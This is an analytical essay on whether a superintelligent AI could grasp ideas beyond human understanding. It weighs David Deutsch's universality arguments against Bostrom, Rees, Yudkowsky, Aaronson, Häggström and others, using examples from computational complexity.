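Bostrom first compares humans with other animals. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a web page about his book, attributes our species' dominance to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. Bostrom argues that much of the gap comes from particular features of the human brain, and that neither speed nor numbers explain it. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these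 animals has developed complex language or long-term planning like ours, while small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have both. He concludes that a quality superintelligence would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed these animals.

The hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they seem. As Bostrom says in a note, an isolated band may have inherited its language and tools from a much larger population, and it also benefits from what its ancestors learned. But chimpanzees raised among people are also exposed to human language, and they do not learn it as children do. The comparison with animals is therefore good evidence that brain design matters. The claim that a further improvement in design would make as large a difference is an extrapolation from a single example, the gap between animals and people.

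Bostrom's second comparison is with people who lack one specific ability. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise simple tunes, although most of their other abilities are normal. Some autistic people find social understanding very difficult but function well in other ways. These cases suggest that ordinary human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as on general intelligence. Evolution need not have produced every useful circuit, so there may be valuable talents that no human has. Bostrom thinks that a new set of circuits as useful as those for language would make us superintelligent.

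*Superintelligence 5* mentions vision as a model for such talents. People recognise a face at a glance because a large part of the brain is devoted to seeing, but they have to work through most mathematics step by step. A machine with software dedicated to mathematics in the same way might see at once that a proof fails, which would be an enormous advantage. But a mathematician who found the same error after a month would understand it too, just as someone with amusia can learn from the printed notes that two tunes are the same. The argument from missing circuits therefore strongly supports the possibility of new talents, but it gives much less reason to think there are ideas we could never understand.

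### Whether one form can replace another

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could eventually do by first building something better. He says the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time create the other two. Humanity also has the same indirect reach if we can eventually build any of them.

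Direct reach is harder to compare, and he thinks the three forms may have no definite order. A fast mind would be best at long chains of steps that must be done in sequence, and a collective at work that its members can divide. He considers quality superintelligence the most capable "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the other two. Such problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that could be checked separately. He doubts, for example, that even an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

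His claim about indirect reach concerns tasks, while Deutsch's concerns understanding. If people built a machine that cured a disease by a method they could not follow, the cure would be within their indirect reach, but the explanation might not be. So even if people could build a superintelligence, they might not be able to understand everything it knew.

### What "qualitatively smarter" could mean

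Calling a machine's intelligence qualitatively different from ours may mean only that it has an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Such a machine might plan a city's transport system in a minute and then misread a simple map. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" is of this kind. The machine could constantly surprise people without having any thoughts that a human could not have.

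Such a mind's concepts might also be unfamiliar to us but translatable. Suppose a medical system uses forty measurements to place patients in a category that doctors have no name for. Doctors might need months to learn what the category means and why it predicts recovery, and even then they might not recognise it as quickly as the system does. Similarly, no physicist in 1700 had the concept of entropy, a measure of disorder, but students now learn it.

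The strongest claim is that humans could never learn some of the machine's concepts, however long they lived and whatever lessons, notes or computers they had. This inability to form a concept is called cognitive closure. Only this claim contradicts Deutsch, who can accept strange profiles and strange concepts that people could be taught.

An explanation can be too long for anyone now alive to finish and still be translatable. If it filled a billion pages, someone reading 300 pages a day would need more than 9,000 years to read it. A reader a thousand times faster would need about nine years, and enough memory to keep track of the argument. Deutsch allows for improvements in both speed and memory, so he would still count the explanation as one that people could understand.

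Bostrom's account of quality superintelligence does not clearly claim that some ideas are beyond human understanding. He says some problems might need new ways of representing the world that are too deep or complicated for people "to discover or use effectively", but people might still be able to learn an idea they could not discover. In a note, he accepts that an average person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation, but says he is interested in what minds can achieve with finite memory in a reasonable time. Read this way, he and Deutsch could both be right.

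Bostrom speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. But philosophy might progress slowly for other reasons, such as a lack of decisive experiments. Even if humans are bad at philosophy, they may still be able to understand its answers.

### The argument that only the equipment is better

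One critic of the word "superintelligence" argues that people who use it describe better equipment but imply a new form of thought. These people point out that computer components are millions of times faster than nerve cells, that machines can hold more in memory, and that copies of a program can share what they learn instantly, and then conclude that machines will have thoughts no human could conceive. The critic objects that being much faster doesn't make something different in kind. In the critic's view, "the 'super' is in the equipment, not the intelligence", and a better name would be "super-equipped intelligence".

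This is a fair criticism of arguments from hardware speed, since a faster processor running the falling-ball program would never find the right rule. But Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence relies mainly on comparisons with animals and with people who have specific deficits, and he attributes the differences to how brains are organised.

The critic also argues that no new form of thought is possible. On this theory, intelligence means resolving conflicts between information, goals and resources, and there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing so. Better equipment could improve a mind's use of these modes but could not add a ninth. Even if the list is complete, its categories may be too broad to support the conclusion. One mode, restructuring, could describe both a child rearranging toy bricks and Einstein revising the concepts of space and time. Two minds could use all eight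 modes and still differ greatly in the ideas they could form.

The critic then argues that if a superintelligence can explain its results to people, given enough time and background, those results are not beyond human understanding. The critic sees no clear reason to call results intelligent if they cannot be explained even in principle, since they might be noise.

People can often check a result without understanding how it was found. If a machine gives two factors of a 300-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. Someone guessing the outcomes of 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no experiments would get them all right only about once in a million attempts, so a machine that predicts all 20 is very unlikely to be guessing. Results like these are clearly not noise, even if nobody can follow the machine's reasoning.

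This reply refutes the claim that an unexplainable result could not be intelligent. It doesn't show that unexplainable results exist, because a machine that cannot explain itself might just be bad at explaining. The critic's claim that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner doesn't settle this either, because it generalises from human experts teaching other humans, and whether it extends to other minds is the point in dispute.

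Someone who accepts the equipment argument can still think AI is dangerous, because they expect ordinary mistakes to become disastrous when a machine makes them very quickly and controls something important, such as a power grid.

### Yudkowsky on the space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that people underestimate how different minds could be because they have met only a narrow range of them. He pictures a map of all possible mind designs, with every human who has ever lived inside one tiny dot. Humans have to be similar because members of a sexually reproducing species must have compatible designs. AI systems don't have this restriction, so "artificial intelligence" covers almost everything outside the dot, and two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

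Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supports this by counting possible designs. If designing a mind involves at least a billion binary choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds. Each one is another chance for a claim about every mind to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. Deutsch's claim that no mind could have greater reach than ours is about every possible mind, so the count seems to make it very unlikely.

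But a large number of cases does not by itself make a universal claim doubtful. Infinitely many whole numbers end in zero, and all of them are divisible by five. Many of the designs could also be the same mind for practical purposes. Filling a billion bits of a program's unused storage in different ways gives 2^1,000,000,000 versions that behave identically. Yudkowsky himself limits his claim about what some mind might be like to logically consistent properties. If Deutsch is right that an explanation beyond human reach is impossible, searching a larger space will not turn one up.

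The argument is much stronger as a warning against expecting AI to resemble us. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a reason that does not depend on counting designs. Animal intelligence developed under pressure to survive in a dangerous physical world, to reproduce and to deal with other animals, whereas very different pressures shape AI. These pressures are likely to give AI different strengths and weaknesses from ours, and may well give it unfamiliar concepts, though ones that people could learn. Showing that some concepts could never be translated would require a further argument about what human minds cannot represent.

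In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many. Deutsch can use the same premise for the opposite purpose, because if every mind is software, a computer that can run any program could run all of them, however far apart they are on Yudkowsky's map. He would still have to show that people could understand what those minds understand, since someone can carry out every step of a calculation without knowing what it is for.

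## Whether speed and memory are the only hardware differences between minds

If every mind is software running on some machine, people might fall short of another mind because their machine is worse or because their program is. Deutsch treats these possibilities separately. His argument about hardware, as he gave it in his interview with Patel, comes down to three premises:

1. Human brains are computationally universal, so they can run any program, given enough time and memory.
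2. Universal machines differ only in how fast they run and how much they can store.
3. Technology can raise a person's speed and memory to the level of any other being's.

Deutsch concludes that no other mind could have hardware that would put its thoughts permanently beyond our understanding. An alien or an AI might be far ahead of us, but only by having more speed or memory, which we could also add. His claim that people are universal explainers, able to make full use of such hardware, is about software, and he argues for it separately.

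### How one machine simulates another

Suppose a laptop has to run a game written for an old console with a different processor. The laptop stores the contents of the console's memory as a list of numbers. It reads the game's next instruction, looks up what the console would have done, changes the numbers to match and moves on. If the console had a multiplication instruction and the laptop doesn't, the laptop can work out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times. The game plays exactly as it did on the console. If each console instruction takes 50 laptop instructions, the game needs 50 times as many steps, plus some memory for the list, so the difference between the two processors becomes a difference in speed and memory.

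The best evidence that brains are universal computers is that a person with a pencil, enough paper and a table of rules could carry out the same computations as a laptop. Alan Turing modelled his abstract computer on a clerk calculating by hand. Deutsch also holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, and brains are physical. If both claims are right, a person could in principle work through a computer's simulation of an alien's brain by hand.

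Deutsch accepts that this could take far too long. He told Patel that no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of time and memory. But he thinks it is essential to distinguish limits of time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute at all. A pocket calculator with fixed functions has the second kind of limit, which more memory wouldn't remove.

He even thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rearranged it neuron by neuron. The brain would have much less memory than ours and none of our specialised parts, but he says people never use all of either. He adds that the project would be highly immoral, because it would create a person with deficient hardware. If he is right, Rees's chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory because of the program its brain runs.

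### Replacing a specialised part of the brain

Bostrom's argument from amusia seems to count against Deutsch, because it suggests that some talents depend on dedicated circuits and that there may be useful circuits no human has. Deutsch answers by imagining someone born without the part of the brain needed for love, or for mathematical insight. That part would normally communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, so someone fitted with it could feel love.

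This is a good answer when the missing part is one that other people have, provided the device is fast enough. If the brain needs a signal within a tenth of a second, a device that takes a minute to compute it is useless. A circuit that no human has ever had is a harder case, because the rest of the brain evolved alongside the usual human parts and might have no way of using signals from an alien's circuit. Engineers would then have to redesign the parts that receive the signals, and perhaps the parts connected to those. This is consistent with the theory of computation, but as they replace more of the brain, it becomes less clear that the original person gains the insight.

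The claim that a machine could compute the right signals is also easy to overinterpret, because it requires so little. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives an example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits. A table could list every possible history of their conversation, with one person's next reply beside each. It would be far too big to fit inside the observed universe, but it would be finite, so in theory a computer could produce that person's side of any such conversation by looking up the replies. Computability therefore can't rule out a machine that talks like a person, and any obstacle would have to come from the time or memory required.

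The same is true of Deutsch's device. Some machine could almost certainly compute the signals, but it might have to be impractically large. For a part of the human brain, a machine of practical size could probably do it, since a small lump of tissue already does.

### The travelling salesman problem

Deutsch himself mentioned a case where speed matters. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. Deutsch told Patel that there are many such problems we couldn't solve in the age of the universe.

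The simplest method is to measure every tour. With 25 cities, the salesman has 24 choices for the first stop, 23 for the next and so on. Each tour can run in either direction, so the number of different tours is half of 24 × 23 × … × 1, or about 3.1 × 10²³. A computer that checks a billion tours a second would take about ten million years.

A computer a million times faster would finish in just under ten years. But if it also ran for ten million years, it could handle only 29 cities, four more than the slower machine. Going from 25 cities to 29 multiplies the number of tours by 25 × 26 × 27 × 28, or about 490,000, and a thirtieth city would multiply it by a further 29.

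The Held–Karp method, published in 1962, avoids most of this work. Suppose the salesman started in London, passed through Paris, Rome and Berlin, and is now in Madrid. He could have visited the three cities in between in six orders. The best way to complete the trip depends only on where he is and which cities remain, so the method keeps the shortest of the six routes and discards the rest. If he had passed through 12 cities, it would keep one route out of 479 million.

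The method solves a problem with *n* cities in roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps by building up from small groups of cities to larger ones. For 25 cities, that is about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, which takes about 20 seconds at a billion steps per second. It must also store about 200 million intermediate results, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

With Held–Karp, a computer a million times *slower* than the original would find the shortest tour in about eight months, while the computer that is a million times faster and checks every tour would take more than ten times as long. The better method also makes extra hardware more useful. With a million times the speed and about 460,000 times the memory, Held–Karp could handle 43 cities in 20 seconds instead of 25.

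This partly supports Deutsch, because a better method can help more than any likely improvement in hardware, and people can use it as soon as they learn it. But at one step a second, a person working by hand would need more than 660 years to solve the 25-city problem, even if they never slept or lost any of the 200 million results. The laptop can find the route and the person can't, although they differ only in speed and memory.

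### When quantity decides what is possible

Aaronson's field, computational complexity theory, studies how the time and memory needed for a problem grow with its size. It mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, such as *n*², from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, a computer taking a billion steps a second finishes *n*² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. Aaronson says such gaps are so vast that "one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

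Enough speed or memory would remove these gaps, so they are not differences in kind. But the amount needed may be more than the universe can supply. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ tours, close to the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine will ever check them all. A mind limited to checking every tour would be as unable to find the answer as one whose hardware made the problem impossible.

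Mathematics offers a more important example. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the task of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer could try every possible string of symbols, but Aaronson notes that for *n* = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Gödel saw that a machine that needed only about *n* or *n*² steps could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The question of whether a polynomial-time method exists is equivalent to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly all specialists assume the answer is no.

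Suppose one mind had a fast method for finding proofs and another had to search through every string. Both would be universal, and given unlimited time each could find any proof the other found. In practice, the first would answer questions in an afternoon that the second would never get through. But the method is a program, so the second mind would catch up once it had a copy.

Quantum computers might give one side an advantage this large even if both sides have the best possible programs. They can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. Most kinds of universal machine can also solve the same problems in polynomial time, but quantum computers may be an exception. They could find the prime factors of a large number in a polynomial number of steps, and nobody knows a method that would let ordinary computers do so. As far as anyone knows, brains have no such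 method either. Deutsch can reply that people can build and use quantum computers, but his argument then depends less on the universality of brains than on the claim that technology will supply whatever brains lack.

Complexity theory gives little reason to think that machines can't overtake people. Aaronson points out that the problems experts call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers. People also seldom need perfect solutions. A delivery company, for example, would be happy with a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest.

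Aaronson does describe one kind of problem that people still handled far better than computers when he wrote. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. The standard programs for logical puzzles would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, because they didn't detect the overall reason for the failure. Aaronson was cautious about generalizing from this, and said that anyone who believes people have a lasting advantage at noticing such patterns must explain why no efficient program could ever detect them.

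### Finite brains and human error

Strictly speaking, no brain or computer is universal, because Turing's abstract machine has unlimited memory, and any real machine has too little memory for infinitely many programs. This limit applies to every physical mind, however advanced, so it doesn't put any of them in a different class from us. The useful test is whether extra memory lets a machine run larger programs. It does for a laptop, and for a person who can always fetch another notebook.

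People also make mistakes, but they can overcome this by taking more time. Someone who slips once in every thousand steps will get a 10,000-step calculation right only about once in 22,000 attempts. If they do each step three times and keep the majority answer, the chance of success rises to about 97 per cent, provided the slips are independent.

### Whether following the steps is understanding

Deutsch's conclusion is about understanding, so it needs more than the fact that people can carry out every step of a computation. A careful ten-year-old could do a calculation in quantum theory by copying symbols according to a table of rules, without knowing what the symbols stood for or why anyone wanted the answer. If a page of the table went missing, the child couldn't work out what had been on it, though a physicist might.

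The philosopher John Searle used a similar case to argue that computers don't understand anything. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to write convincing answers to questions in Chinese. Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rules and notes as well as the person.

That reply may be right about Searle's room, but it doesn't help Deutsch. If someone simulated an alien physicist by hand, the whole system might understand the alien's physics while the person doing the simulation still didn't. Rees could accept that without changing his mind. Similarly, if the ape's brain ran a human mind, its skull would contain a person who understood quantum theory, but no ape would understand it. So even if a human brain could run an alien's mind, that wouldn't show that we could think the alien's thoughts.

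Aaronson discusses another answer to Searle, which gives speed and memory more importance than Deutsch does. Searle's story leads readers to picture a very simple program, like the giant table of conversations. The table wouldn't understand its replies, but it would also be too large to exist. A program small enough to exist would have to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason to give the same replies. On this view, two machines could behave identically while only the more efficient one understood what it was doing. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to commit himself to it.

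He is more willing to include time in the definition of knowledge, and suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer is the same fact. By this standard, someone who would need centuries to answer each question about a theory doesn't yet know the theory. Deutsch could agree and reply that a faster brain would solve the problem.

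It is hard to say exactly what an unaided brain can do. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer isn't. He cites Drucker's work on using a collection of stock photographs to extend memory for mental arithmetic. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch attributes to Einstein the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and treats computers as a continuation of the same practice.

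### Extending a person with technology

Patel objected to the idea that people can easily expand their brains' speed and memory without limit. Deutsch reasons that if anyone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking equally fast. But owning a fast computer is very different from thinking fast.

Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, and a computer takes over everything except one day of thinking. Even if the computer works instantly, the project still takes a day, which is 100 times faster. A mind that did all the thinking itself at a million times human speed would finish in about nine seconds. To keep up, people would have to speed up the thinking inside their heads, which no external tool can do. In his book, Deutsch expects connections between people and computers to improve until there are "add-ons for the brain".

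Someone with enough add-ons might not still be the same person. If the add-ons did a million times as much computing as the brain they were attached to, the result might be a new mind with the human being as one of its smaller parts. Deutsch could compare the change to growing up. A physicist of forty can think thoughts that were beyond her at four, but we still consider her the same person. The comparison works best if the change is gradual and the person's memories and aims survive it.

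But even if the person survives, the claim has changed, because Rees was talking about human brains as they are, and they might have limits that improved brains would not. Someone who thought a million times faster than anyone alive today would also be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Deutsch's argument that we are equal to any future mind therefore depends on people being able to become what Bostrom would call superintelligent.

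### Häggström's objection

Even if people could eventually match any machine, the machines might get there first. Replying to a reader of his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) says that Deutsch is confused about the risks of AI. The reader then quotes Häggström's fuller argument from his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016).

Häggström disputes Deutsch's statement that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". He replies that even if Deutsch's theory of universality is correct, people have plenty of shortcomings "here and now". The theory does not rule out robots that could exterminate humanity, he argues, and such a difference in military power would surely be important. Häggström adds that by Deutsch's reasoning he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both of them are universal explainers.

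The reader objected that Deutsch had never claimed people couldn't be wiped out. This is a fair defence of the hardware argument, which is about what people could eventually think and understand. But who loses a chess game or a war depends on the abilities each side has at the time, so Deutsch's phrase "every important sense" covers far more than his argument supports.

The gap might also last. Suppose that the speed of machine thought doubles every year, and that augmented people follow the same path ten years later. People would eventually reach every speed that machines reach, but the machines would always be 1,024 times faster. Deutsch's premise about technology and Häggström's warning would both be true. To be equal in practice, people would have to add new technology to their brains almost as soon as it existed, and it is probably much easier to install a faster processor in a computer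 than in a brain.

The reader also quoted a critic of AI safety research who accepts Deutsch's view of universality and estimates that an AI with a thousand times the processing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem. That would still be a large advantage over one person, and the estimate is too low for work in which each step depends on the one before.

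### Narayanan and Kapoor on tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to measure machines against an unaided brain. In a 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they reject a biological conception of human ability and say that our mastery of tools, including AI, makes human intelligence special. Häggström points to what people lack now, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how far people have already extended their abilities with tools. When AI improves, people who use it often become more capable too.

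They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where huge amounts of computation give a decisive advantage, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

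Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never supposed a savannah-dweller could predict elections. They claim that modern forecasters, with good data, training and fairly simple software, are already close to the lowest error possible. Neither Alexander's point about evolution nor the importance of tools settles whether this is true. Only a comparison with machine forecasts can show how close the best human teams are to the limit.

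Counting AI as a human tool can also make it too easy to say that people keep up with it. Anyone who copies a chess program's moves will play as well as the program, but the program chooses every move. A fairer test is whether the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone.

A person might improve a machine's forecasts even if the person is a much worse forecaster. Suppose the person's average squared error is four times the machine's and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average of their forecasts puts 80 per cent of the weight on the machine's, and its average squared error is 20 per cent below the machine's own. If the person's average squared error is a hundred times the machine's, the improvement falls to about 1 per cent. If the person makes all the machine's errors plus some unrelated ones, the best weight for the person's forecast is zero.

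Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the step from cleverer machines to Häggström's robots. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage from their original essay that splits intelligence into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and supervising it. A very capable machine could have little power if people had to approve whatever it did. But speed matters here too, because someone who had to approve a million actions a day would have less than a tenth of a second for each, even working around the clock.

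## Whether anything that can be explained could be beyond human understanding

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also denies that people who gave themselves hardware as good as any other mind's might still lack a program that could form some of that mind's ideas. He argues that if people could never understand something that another being understands, part of the world would be inexplicable, so he compares believing in such a limit to appealing to the supernatural.

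### Good explanations and the jump to universality

Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for what it is supposed to explain. His main example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth of the seasons. Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, lets the crops die each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld with Hades. A storyteller could replace the goddess, the daughter or the reason for the visit and still account for winter. Astronomers explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, and that explanation fails without the tilt.

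The tilt also implies that July is a winter month in Australia. A Greek who learned this could have repaired the myth by having Demeter send the warmth south. Astronomers could not have made a similar repair to their explanation if July had turned out to be warm everywhere. Deutsch thinks supernatural explanations are bad because they are easy to repair. He puts the idea of a realm that only superhumans can understand in the same class, since anyone could claim that the real reason for any puzzling fact lies there.

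Deutsch also argues that a system built for a limited purpose can become universal after a small change. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but the Indian system can express any whole number with ten digits because each digit's value depends on its position. He calls a change like this a jump to universality, and thinks our ancestors' brains made one when they became able to create explanations. A review on the website Fourmilab likens the emergence of the human brain to a phase transition, a sudden change such as water freezing.

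Deutsch's argument that every general intelligence is a person starts from how hard it is to know which ideas a problem will need. In a conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker hosted and published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he gave the example of electricity. Nobody in 1900 would have predicted that uranium would help supply it a century later. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. So a general intelligence must be free to consider any idea, including ideas about which problems to work on and what to value. Deutsch considers a being with that freedom a person.

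Pinker agreed that such a machine's knowledge would have to be unrestricted, but asked why its goals would have to be as well. He said people could tell it to find a cure and let it choose the method. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals, such as whether to pursue steam or solar power, and would stop making progress if it could never revise the values it used to settle them.

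Even if Deutsch is right about goals, this doesn't show that all persons can understand the same things. Two beings might both choose their own aims and invent their own explanations, while one could form ideas that the other couldn't. Deutsch's essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) adds an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper that all thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. For this reason Deutsch avoids the word "intelligence", and he said in a 2011 radio interview with Krys Boyd on KERA's *Think* that the word wrongly suggests a special ability that delivers good knowledge. But two beings can share a method and differ in what they achieve with it, just as two boats can both fish with nets while only one has nets that reach the fish living at 500 metres.

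### Three ways something could be beyond us

When someone says that part of reality is beyond human understanding, they might mean any of three things:

- No explanation of it exists.
- An explanation exists, but no human mind could hold it.
- An explanation exists that people could learn from someone else but would never discover.

The limits of a particular mind do not make the world inexplicable. A dog watching a solar eclipse will never understand why the sky has gone dark, but the eclipse still has an explanation, which is that the Moon is blocking the Sun.

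Deutsch's conclusion that people can understand everything in nature needs two premises: that everything in nature has an explanation, and that people can understand every explanation. Someone who believes in miracles rejects the first premise, while Rees accepts it and doubts the second. Deutsch's argument depends mainly on treating these doubts as the same, so that claiming a permanent limit on human understanding is just another way of claiming that the world is not explicable. This is a mistake if "explicable" means explicable to some possible mind. If it means explicable to people, the step is valid but assumes that people are universal explainers, which Rees questions.

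Deutsch's view of learning makes the third claim less of a threat to him. In his 2019 essay, he says that people learn one another's behaviour, including language, by guessing what it means and correcting the guesses. On this view, a teacher can't transfer knowledge directly to a pupil, and anyone who can learn a theory can make the guesses it consists of, so they could in principle have made them without a teacher.

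The practical difference could still be very large. Suppose a theory combines five new ideas, and a learner has to find each one among 1,000 possibilities. If a teacher says whether each guess is right, the learner needs at most 5,000 guesses, which takes 83 minutes at one guess a second. Without a teacher, if the learner can't tell whether any idea is right until all five are, they may have to try 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 32 million years at the same rate. Deutsch can accept this, because the learner lacks only speed.

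### Whether Deutsch can rule out the second claim

Deutsch needs an argument that humans can understand every explanation, and it can't assume that people are universal explainers. His supporters sometimes look for one in the theory of computation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* says that universal explainers follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any procedure that can be stated as exact rules. But Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone installed one, and he doesn't regard apes as explainers. A laptop is also a universal computer but not an explainer. As Deutsch told Pinker, a universal computer starts with almost none of the knowledge it needs, and somebody has to create that knowledge.

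In the same conversation, he argued that no program can be more than an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no program can exceed the abilities of a universal computer. That limit does apply to every program, including one that only plays noughts and crosses, so it doesn't show that all programs capable of creating explanations have the same reach.

The idea of a jump to universality doesn't fill the gap. Anyone can check that the Indian numeral system expresses every whole number, because mathematicians know exactly what the whole numbers are, but nobody has a comparable description of all possible explanations. It isn't safe to infer universality from a long run of success either. In the third century BC, Archimedes devised a system for naming numbers up to 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros. People who used it could have counted every grain of sand in a universe packed with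 sand without running out of names. They would have thought from experience that the system was universal, even though it couldn't name larger numbers.

Deutsch could reply that Archimedes could have extended his system. He thinks people differ from numerals because they can notice faults in their own ideas and change them. This is the best support for his view, and it suggests that human progress has no fixed end. But endless progress doesn't guarantee that people will understand everything that can be explained. A bishop on an infinite chessboard, for example, never runs out of new squares but can't reach any square of the other colour.

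In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch says that nobody could prove from an AGI program's initial state what it would never think, short of running it. If the same is true of people, nobody can prove that people could never think of a particular idea. But that could be true even if nobody can prove it. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians don't currently know whether a program searching for an odd perfect number would ever find one, but that doesn't mean one exists.

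When Patel asked what could falsify the theory that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it was a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. He defended it by arguing that each claim of insolubility is a bad explanation. Someone could say without giving a reason that simulating a brain is impossible, but they could just as well say that a robot following a script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Deutsch said that people need an explanation of why something is impossible in order to believe that it is.

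Deutsch's example of a limit with a proper explanation is undecidability. No computer program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If a law of physics depended on a function like that, physicists could not calculate some of its values. Deutsch pointed out that they could still write the function into their equations and study its properties, so they would still understand the law even though they could not make some predictions.

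This is a good reason not to give up on any particular problem. A physicist who says quantum gravity is beyond human minds, but can't say what about it is beyond them, has explained nothing. But Rees's suggestion is about brains, and the detailed scientific explanation of brains would make limits unsurprising. He doesn't use human limits to explain any physical fact. The undecidable function is also a poor guide, because no possible computer can compute it, whereas Rees is asking about limits that people have and other minds might not.

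Deutsch also argues in the book that people cannot be living in a small bubble of explicable things inside an inexplicable universe, because events inside the bubble would depend on what happened outside and so would be inexplicable too. This argument works against the first claim if nothing outside the bubble has an explanation. Used against the second claim, it conflicts with something Deutsch said to Pinker. He said that the movement of one atom years earlier may have led to Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo, but that historians explain the defeat by strategy, guns and the number of soldiers. If a good explanation of a battle can leave out the atoms, a good explanation of atoms could leave out some deeper level that no human can understand.

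Deutsch's remarks about uranium suggest a possible test. He thinks that a machine restricted to a limited range of ideas would make progress for a while and then stop, so if human thought were restricted, people should expect their progress to stop too. He agrees that there has been some slowdown, and told The Spectator Australia that progress in fundamental science has been "far too slow". Patel suggested to him that scientists have already made the easiest discoveries, but Deutsch blamed a stultified academic culture and said that people could undo the mistakes responsible. He may be right, but if he can attribute any slowdown to bad institutions, no slowdown could count as evidence against his view.

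None of these arguments rules out the second claim unless we assume that people are universal explainers, but they do make it harder to argue that people will never solve a specific problem.

### Fodor, McGinn and Chomsky on bounded minds

Several philosophers and scientists who don't believe in the supernatural have argued that human understanding has limits. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any mind with a definite structure will be unable to think some thoughts. He thought this was true on almost any theory of the mind, whether the mind consists of many specialised parts or one general learning mechanism.

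The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from biology. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. He argued that the mind's inborn structure similarly lets children learn a language quickly and scientists pick out a few promising theories from countless possible ones, but must also put other theories out of reach. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguished problems, which people may be able to solve with the concepts they can form, from mysteries, which they can't. He later used the example of rats, which can learn complicated mazes but not one where the correct turn depends on prime numbers.

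The inference from the mind's structure to limits on what it can understand is weaker than Fodor and Chomsky suggest. A mind that prefers some ideas must leave others until later, but it may still reach them. A computer that tries every possible program in order of length is strongly biased toward short programs, yet it will eventually reach any given program. To show that people can never grasp an idea, Fodor and Chomsky would need to show that the mind's structure excludes it completely.

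But Deutsch's supporters can't use this example as it stands, because the computer reaches every program without understanding any of them. A person who wrote down every possible page of symbols would eventually write the correct theory of quantum gravity, along with a vast number of wrong ones, and might be unable to tell which one was correct.

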